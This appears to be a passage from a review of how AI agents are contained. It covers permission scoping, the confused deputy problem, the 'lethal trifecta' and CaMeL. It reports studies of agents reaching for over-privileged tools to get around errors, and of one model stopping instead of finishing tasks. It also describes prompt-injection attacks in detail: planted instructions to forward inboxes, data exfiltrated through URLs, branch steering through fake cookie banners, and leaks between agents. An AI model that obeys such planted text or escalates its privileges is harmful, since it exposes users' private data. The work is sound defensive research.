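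The disagreement depends partly on how long models will be able to do serious damage but not yet break out of a well-built sandbox. A box adds little if that period is short, but if it lasts for years, even an imperfect box could prevent many accidents, and the habit of connecting every new model would be harmful. Either way, the forum explanation depends on safety advocates having had considerable influence over companies such as Microsoft. A campaign would have had to persuade executives who were publicly announcing a race, and the advocates could not agree on what to ask for.

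Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, offers a third explanation. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, refusing to use them means giving up more. The
 paper divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage, which engineers call the blast radius, has grown with agents' abilities and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic's developers were more productive as a result.

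Suppose, for example, that the yearly chance of a serious failure falls from 10% to 1%, while the damage from one rises from $1 million to $20 million. The expected loss doubles, from $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A company would still gain on average if the wider access produced more than $100,000 of extra work a year. But its worst year would be 20 times as costly, which is why Anthropic concentrates on limiting the damage a failure can do.

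This explanation suits the agents of 2025 and 2026 better than the products that came first. The new Bing, for example, helped people plan holidays. When Operator came out, Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described companies as racing to free AI from the chat box, but noted that all the demonstrations involved tasks that were already easy to do without an agent, such as buying concert tickets. Users would have lost little by waiting, although a company might have lost a lot to a rival that did not wait. The calculation also depends on who makes it, because Anthropic earns money when customers use its agents, while customers or strangers may bear some of the damage from a failure.

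WebGPT's developers had proposed that models should face a higher burden of proof as they improve. Anthropic adds that the benefits of access also rise as models improve. The two positions are compatible as long as the evidence of safety improves quickly enough, and Anthropic argues for adoption only if products "can be made safe". However, companies face commercial pressure to grant access even before they have that evidence.

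Competition and customer demand therefore seem to best explain why connected products arrived in 2023. Anthropic's reasoning helps explain why access kept growing once agents could do valuable work. The critics' dismissal of boxing probably mattered less, though it left few people arguing for a modest box when one might have been easy to add.

### What the designers of the box took for granted

If Anyone Builds It describes how sceptics once pictured AI as a sealed machine that could affect the world only through highly trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. Most of that picture's assumptions no longer hold for the AI systems people use.

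| | The boxed AI | The connected product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | One, in a guarded place | Many copies, serving millions of people |
| Guardian | A trained and suspicious gatekeeper | An ordinary user with work to finish |
| Output | Narrow answers to questions | Clicks, commands, purchases and messages |
| Source of danger | The AI | The AI, its users, and outsiders who attack it |
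| Access to the world | A leak to close | A feature to sell |

Rare failures become common when many copies of an agent are running. If an agent goes badly wrong in one task out of a million, a laboratory that runs a hundred tasks a day should expect a failure about once every 27 years. A company whose customers run ten million tasks a day should expect about ten failures a day, and no staff of gatekeepers could read that many conversations.

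The user has replaced the gatekeeper and has different aims. In Yudkowsky's game, the gatekeeper's only task was to keep the AI in, and the AI player had to spend hours arguing for release. An agent's user grants access at the start because the agent can't do the job without it. Anthropic distinguishes software developers, who can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, from office workers, who should not have to. Some users are a source of danger themselves, because they may ask an agent to get around a security check that annoys them or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

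When an AI acts directly, no person has to carry out its plans. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the old worry about an oracle's designs with a woman called Alice, the only person the AI may talk to. The AI acts through her when she builds what it describes, but she can still hesitate, ask a colleague or notice that something looks wrong. When an agent runs its own commands, nobody has that opportunity unless an engineer adds a check.

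The old plans also paid little attention to outsiders. A stranger had no way to reach an AI in a sealed room, but anyone can publish a web page for an agent to read. *WebGPT* had considered what the model might do to the web. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, examines threats from the web and concludes that most malicious input is more dangerous to WebGPT than to a language model on its own. WebGPT passes outside text to the model without cleaning it and has no defence against text that hijacks its goal. The ten commands limited what a hijacked model could do but did not stop a web page from hijacking it.

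### How much can one web request carry?

The change in output can be measured in bits. An oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" conveys at most log₂ 3 bits per answer, or about 1.58. A thousand answers convey at most 1,585 bits, or 198 bytes, enough for two or three short sentences of plain text.

A single web request of 4,096 bytes contains 32,768 bits. At 1.585 bits per answer, it can carry as much information as about 20,700 answers from the oracle. A person who asked the oracle one question a minute, day and night, would need just over two weeks to receive that much.

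A read-only browser leaves this channel open. To fetch a page, the browser has to send the page's address, and an agent that can write its own addresses can put private data in them, as in the attack on Claude Code that hid secret keys in the name of a computer. WebGPT's design was much more restrictive because the model could only choose among existing links. If an attacker owned a page with 64 links, each click would reveal log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Even if the model spent all 100 of its actions on such clicks, it would reveal at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes. The model's search queries could hold more, but they went only to Bing.

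These figures are upper limits on the amount of information, and they do not measure harm. One bit is enough to tell a burglar whether a house is empty, while most long web requests are harmless. The designer of an oracle could keep the total small and consider the worst message that would fit. The designer of an agent that sends documents to customers all day has to allow large messages, and can only restrict where they go and which data the agent can put in them.

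## How can an agent's permissions be cut down to what its task needs?

Unlike a Multics program, an agent gets its task from a sentence a user types, and what the task involves often becomes clear only after the agent has started. Permission scoping (choosing which tools, objects and data an agent may use, and for how long) therefore takes some guesswork.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. But the list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read other emails and send a message. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both Alice's list and the planted instruction as text returned by a tool, and following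 either requires more access than it had at first. The system can't refuse every extension of access without stopping the agent from finishing its task, or grant every extension without letting it send the inbox to the stranger.

The same action can also be proper for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to teach an agent a procedure. One skill analyses a code repository and sends the report to an outside address. That is fine if the user asked to share the report, but not if the user wanted a summary on their own machine. Wu and colleagues therefore tested skills against particular tasks instead of sorting them into safe and malicious. They confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10%, did something that a task had not authorised or did not need.

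### One token, forty tools

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, show how much unneeded access an ordinary set-up can give an agent. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories, with an older type of access token that covers repositories in general. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach.

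If the user can reach 30 repositories, the assistant has up to 16 × 30 = 480 combinations of a writing tool and a repository. To summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, it needs only two reading tools there. That is 2 of about 1,200 combinations of a tool and a repository, and none of the 480 that can write.

Attackers can exploit any permissions an agent has beyond what its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A newer type of token, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a broken build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Users who don't want to issue a new token for every task will keep using one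 with broad access.

### Where access can be cut

An engineer can limit the GitHub assistant in several places, and a limit in one place leaves gaps that another can close.

| Where to cut | What the assistant gets for the issue summary |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | Two reading tools instead of about 40 tools |
| Each call | A fresh check whenever it uses one of them |
| Arguments | Permission to name only the one repository |
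| Returned data | The open issues, without unrelated personal details |
| Delegation | Helpers that can read the same issues and nothing more |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that limits which tools an agent can see. An agent summarising an email does not need to send, forward or delete anything, so the system leaves those tools off the agent's list. If the surrounding software also refuses calls to unlisted tools, the agent cannot carry out a planted instruction to forward the email. The system reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source has recorded the necessary approval, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. The protection fails if planted text can forge that record. It also ends once the tool is revealed, because the agent can then use it with the wrong recipient.

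Checking each call covers part of this gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether each call, with its specific values, is authorized, as complete mediation requires. An agent given a refund tool to handle one customer's complaint could therefore refund somebody else.

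The arguments of a call are the values the agent fills in, such as an amount and a recipient. Many online services cannot restrict these because they grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an app to act on their account without giving it their password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include such values, but each call would still need its own scope, and the user would end up confirming every step. *Beyond OAuth* proposes to authorise together all the operations that a task implies, then check each call against them by fixed rules.

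A tool that only reads can still reveal too much, so limits on the data it returns matter too. For the calendar bot in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an engineer could have the calendar service return only the meetings of the person asking, or filter the result before it reaches the model. Once the model has the data, it might include it in any later message.

An agent can also gain access through delegation, since it may divide its work among sub-agents and decide what each may do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that addresses this. Before the agent reads any text in the repository, CapScope predicts what access the whole task will need, so text planted there can't influence the prediction. The host software turns the prediction into a limit on access. When the agent creates a sub-agent, it requests access for it, and the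 sub-agent can receive only access that falls within the limit.

### Lending access by the minute

None of these limits sets how long a permission lasts. An agent that needed to write to a repository for ten minutes may still be able to do so eight hours later. A system can check every call in that time and correctly approve each one under a permission that should have ended when the agent no longer needed it. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats authorisation of each call and least privilege over a permission's lifetime as different properties.

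Parkinson and colleagues propose to lend access and charge for it. The GitHub assistant permanently holds only a small baseline, such as permission to read issues. It can borrow more, within bounds that its owner sets, and pays for every minute from a budget that slowly refills. In their example, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total weight by

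1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already reached. The combination has three parts: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things outside. A session with one part pays 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times the basic price, and a session with two parts pays 3 times. The system refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever the budget.

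Suppose the assistant has to repair the build in a public repository. It has already read strangers' issues, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access would add a way to send information out, and reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 points. In the worked example, the assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six, and then gives up all its access. This uses 93 points, including a small addition for repeated requests.

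In a second example, a planted issue tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows read access to private repositories, one a minute, and obtains eight before its remaining allowance is too small for a ninth. When it asks for permission to publish, the system refuses because the session already contains private data and a stranger's text. The owner receives a single request for access to 22 private repositories during what should have been an issue summary, which is hard to overlook.

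Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible, and both examples come from a short simulation without a real agent. They acknowledge that an agent might ignore the prices. The budget would still limit how much access it could hold, but a leak takes only seconds, so limiting how long the agent has access does little to limit the harm. Forbidding the combination gives firmer protection but also restricts honest users. After a session has read both private code and strangers' text, it cannot write to a public repository, even if the user wants to move some of that private code there.

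### Who writes the policy?

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which permissions a task needs, starting from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Dropbox already publish. It ranks the scopes, treating those that cover more tools as broader and more sensitive. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope they have not already granted. It then checks each call and forwards the permitted ones with the user's credentials, without exposing them to the agent.

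The services' developers therefore define the categories, software chooses among them, and the user makes the final decision. Zhu and colleagues chose to calculate the permissions rather than rely on a language model's judgement. When they asked language models to choose the permissions, commercial models reached only 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. But the calculation starts from the agent's plan, so if the agent misunderstands a vague request, MiniScope finds the least access for the wrong plan, and the user has to notice the mistake. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Once the user has approved a scope, MiniScope does not stop a planted instruction from triggering other calls within that scope.

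A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two permissions are each sufficient for a task and neither contains the other. For example, one permission might let an agent read every file but change none, while another lets it read and change the files in a single folder. Either is enough to read one file in that folder. An owner who fears leaks would choose the single folder, and an owner who fears damage would choose read-only access. MiniScope chooses between such permissions using numerical risk scores, which reflect somebody's view of the risks.

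Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to draft the permission rules and ordinary software to enforce them. For the user with Alice's to-do list, it works as follows.

1. The language model reads the user's request and drafts a policy that allows only a search for emails from Alice with the right subject line.
2. The software checks every call, including its arguments. It applies any rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks whatever no rule covers.
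3. After a call, the language model considers whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the text that the tool returned, and reads that text only if it decides to draft a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out the consequences of logical rules, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows and P′ is the new policy, the solver tests whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not.
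5. If the new policy passes, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

Permission to read recent emails expands the agent's access, so it needs approval, but a rule that limits Slack messages to the user's own account narrows access and needs none. If the stranger's instruction causes the language model to draft permission to forward the inbox, the solver will classify that as an expansion too, and the approver can refuse it. An organisation can also add fixed rules that no draft can override.

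Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did its tasks about as well as before. Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions. The approver in this test accepted all of these expansions, to represent a careless user, so the result was due more to the language model's drafting than to the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

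*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write its rules by hand, and because planted text could cause an update to loosen them. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses the second problem if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues concede that a vague request can still produce a policy that allows too much. The solver cannot detect this because it compares each new policy only with the previous one. Progent also does not stop attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

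*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, by independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, proposes setting an agent's permissions before it starts work. The agent gets a permission only if three sources of authority all allow it. The company sets a ceiling for each department. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires. Rules based on company policy ban dangerous combinations, such as both reading a database and contacting outside websites.

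The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions require a higher score. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. An ambiguous task therefore tends to lose its riskiest permissions first. But the classifier uses only the task description, so an attacker who can alter the description can obtain more access.

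*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups tasks into roles. To find out which tools each role requires, the system removes a tool, reruns the task in a sandbox and measures how much the chance of success falls. If a new task could belong to either of two roles, the agent gets only the tools that both roles share, and the user decides whether to grant the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

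### A test of task-based scoping

Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026) reports how well the three sources work together. The data was 600 written tasks at an imaginary company with six departments. Each task was labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

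The model wrongly refused at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the department ceilings raised that share to 23%. Noyan ran no agent, so these figures measure only the accuracy of the model's predictions. In a real company, an agent missing a permission would have to request it or fail, and an agent with every permission it needed could still fail for other reasons.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, wrongly refused a permission in only 11% of tasks after seeing six examples. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly refuse permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

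Noyan measured the gain in security by weighting each permission by its risk and comparing the system with one that gives every task all 15 permissions. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access, and ceilings with the classifier removed 84.4%. Removing permissions that a task needs also raises this score, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The 84.4% should therefore be read alongside the 23% of tasks that lost something they needed.

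Many of the remaining errors came from permissions that were defined too broadly. Permission to read the database covered both harmless and confidential records, and it alone accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. Noyan recommends splitting this permission by the sensitivity of the records before putting more resources into the classifier.

The bans on combining certain permissions added nothing while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a banned combination outside the departments where company policy allowed it. When Noyan removed the classifier, the bans blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data and analytics department. Agents in every department could read uploaded files, so a ban on combining this permission with web requests stopped agents from contacting websites even when their task involved no uploaded file. A check when an agent tries to use both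 permissions would avoid most of these refusals, though Noyan did not test one.

### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

Scoping usually leaves an agent with some choice of tools. If a company has to give its agent both an ordinary form for updating staff records and direct access to the database, it matters which one the agent tries first. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested which tools agents choose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection.

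Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made agents more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

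General safety training did not reliably help. Teaching two small models to refuse harmful requests reduced one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is understandable, because a request to update a staff record is not harmful. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped more, but less so after several errors. Training aimed at the problem itself worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The three models trained this way kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general ability.

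An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They labelled each tool, for example "administer, cost 9/10", and made every ordinary tool fail on the first call and succeed on the second. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show what the labels changed.

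| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer less powerful tools | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the rate that Yang and colleagues had measured, but hardly changed how many tasks the agent finished safely. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. So labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. They did have an effect of their own, because the labels about response times that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues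 added as a comparison did not reduce the rate for any model.

An agent can also avoid powerful tools by giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without help it finished only 19.9% of tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. For this model, the instruction alone worked better than the instruction with labels, and raised the share of tasks it finished safely from 11.9% to 30.0%. Some owners would prefer an agent that stops to one that uses a database password to get around an error. Even with the best combination of help, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool, so an owner who wants to prevent the use of such tools has to withhold them.

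### Whose authority does an agent use?

The GitHub assistant acted with its user's authority because it logged in with the user's token. An agent can instead have its own identity, as an employee has a separate account. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite industry guidance that recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a specific scope. Similarly, an app registered on GitHub under its own name can already obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

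A separate identity lets an administrator cut off the agent without locking out the user, and the records show which of them acted. With a borrowed token, the service's records may show only that somebody with valid permission made a request. But an agent that serves many people needs enough access for all of them, so it may do something for one person that this person has no right to do. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, an employee who cannot open a colleague's calendar might ask the calendar bot what is in it.

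Borrowed authority prevents that, since the bot can open only the calendars that the employee can. But a stranger who plants an instruction could then have the bot do anything the employee can do, which gives the stranger authority they should not have. Neither arrangement is safe unless something also checks who wanted the action and for what task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes making this check whenever an agent calls a tool. The software would consider the whole chain of authority, from the user and the organisation that runs the agent to the agent itself and any sub-agents. The agent could then have its own identity without exceeding its user's rights. Suppose a user can read 30 repositories and the organisation lets the agent read 12, including 5 that the user can read. The agent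 should be able to read at most those 5 for this user, and only 1 if the task concerns only 1.

Existing standards provide some ways to limit an agent's permissions. OAuth can limit an app to certain types of action on a user's account. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

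They also consider it largely unsolved how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. The airline clerk who could not print the full passenger list would take days to rebuild it by guessing names. An agent with the clerk's permissions could try thousands of names in an hour, and each lookup would pass the permission check.

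## How can an agent be limited when it reads text written by strangers?

Writers on AI boxing worried mainly about what the AI might send out. Chalmers also wanted to control what went in, but only to stop the AI from learning about the people confining it. A working agent has a different problem, because some of the text it reads comes from people who want to misuse its access. The agent may be able to do what they ask even if it has only the permissions it needs for its real work.

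### Hardy's compiler

The calendar bot that reveals a colleague's meetings is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else gets to use that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) traces the idea to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system therefore let it write to any file there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

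Narrower permissions would have saved the billing records but left the underlying problem. If the compiler could write only to the statistics file, the system would have refused the user's request. But another user could then have named the statistics file and destroyed the statistics, and the compiler needs permission to write there to do its job. Even a list of only the necessary permissions doesn't solve this, because the compiler had some authority from the company and some from the user, and no way to specify which authority a write relied on.

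Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

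Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of the same problem, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on a stranger's text. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in different parts of its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent is harder to fix because its language model has no such separation between the user's request and a stranger's email.

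### Keeping three kinds of access apart

A developer can limit what a hijacked agent can do even if the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, a planted instruction can make it fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Parkinson and colleagues' pricing scheme forbids the same combination.

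The combination is easy to create by accident. An agent with access to an inbox can read both private data and text written by strangers. It may be able to send data out just by loading an image, because the image's web address can contain stolen data. Willison lists successful attacks on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The companies quickly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the way the data was sent out, but no vendor can do this for users who connect tools from several companies themselves.

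Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since a planted instruction to delete files does harm even if no data leaves.

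In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent that needs all three properties at once should not work unsupervised, but it may switch from one pair of properties to another. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then lose its connection to the outside before it opens internal files.

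Neither rule requires anyone to recognise an attack, which is an advantage over filters that look for planted instructions. Willison distrusts such filters even when their makers claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. But the rules are coarse. Many people want an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, knows their past correspondence and replies without asking. Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, fit its rule badly. A trusted sender might also forward a stranger's message, so the developer has to decide whether trust should depend on who sent the message or who wrote the text.

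### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets one agent have all three kinds of access but controls how data moves between them. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

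1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an email address.
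4. The interpreter labels the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The email is untrusted, so an address taken from it is untrusted too.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. In Willison's example, the reminder goes out if Bob's address is one the user already trusts. Otherwise the system asks the user.

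If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox, nothing is forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the email cannot add one. A subtler attack would cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against this, because sending a message to the extracted address was part of the plan. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy can stop the message. Tymshare's operating system had no such label to show that the name of the billing file had come from a user.

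### What CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, a figure that predates the CaMeL paper's June 2025 revision. *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested CaMeL, Progent and its own rival system on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, with less favourable results for CaMeL.

| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
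|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run this comparison, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. CaMeL's planner writes the code that handles a tool's output without access to that output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added such descriptions for their own tests in October.

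The study tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialists. Giving every agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners therefore seem to lose less. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, worked on the study, so there was no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss.

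Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even with its data policies switched off. The benefit varied widely between models. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL.

Most of the unfinished tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow branches that its planner included at the start. It would have trouble with the previous section's request to carry out Alice's to-do list, because the steps are in Alice's email, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

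The problem is worse for agents that work with a mouse and keyboard, which normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might happen, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

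### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL's fixed plan stops a stranger from adding steps, but a stranger may still influence what happens within the planned steps. If a user asks an agent to book the hotel with the best reviews, fake reviews that contain no instructions can determine which hotel it books. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt an agent's data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies and never with strict ones. This kind of protection therefore depends on good policies, which are much harder to write for a real company than for a test. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users could write them.

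Policies also work poorly for computer use. A rule can forbid emails to unknown addresses, but rules for clicks are harder to write because a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could lead an agent to an attacker's website while the agent was still following its plan, which included closing cookie banners. They call this attack branch steering.

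Another gap appears when agents give one another work. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planner never saw it, but the software copied it into the message for the third agent. Although CaMeL protected each agent, the third treated the whole message as its user's request and also sent the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded in their tests, but the completion rate on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

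Tallam and Miller point out that data can also leak through side effects, as it could from Lampson's hired program. If a plan reads a secret number and repeats a web request that many times, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. They also note that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted and does not check its final answer for planted text that might mislead a human reader.

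### Have products adopted these designs?

Mainstream products do not seem to have adopted CaMeL's whole design. Anthropic's account of its three main agent products describes sandboxes, limits on network access, models trained to resist malicious instructions, and classifiers that inspect what tools return. It also says sub-agents can read untrusted content and pass on only structured facts, much like CaMeL's quarantined model. It does not describe a planner that never sees strangers' text. Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and also uses filters and techniques that mark untrusted text for the model. FIDES chooses one action at a time but hides the tools' results from its planner. Microsoft's main products may not depend on it.

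Much of this is probably because restricted agents leave some tasks unfinished. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who accept that their secure designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that automates one routine process could accept this limit, but it is harder to accept for a vendor whose product is supposed to do whatever the customer asks, especially if that product is a coding agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next step.

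### Training models to resist

Vendors also train models to ignore planted instructions. A model trained this way can still change its plan after reading something new, so the user gives up much less functionality than with CaMeL. But nobody can guarantee that the model will resist the next attack.

Results have improved quickly. The figures below come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports those for Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the rest.

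| Model | Attacks that succeed on one attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
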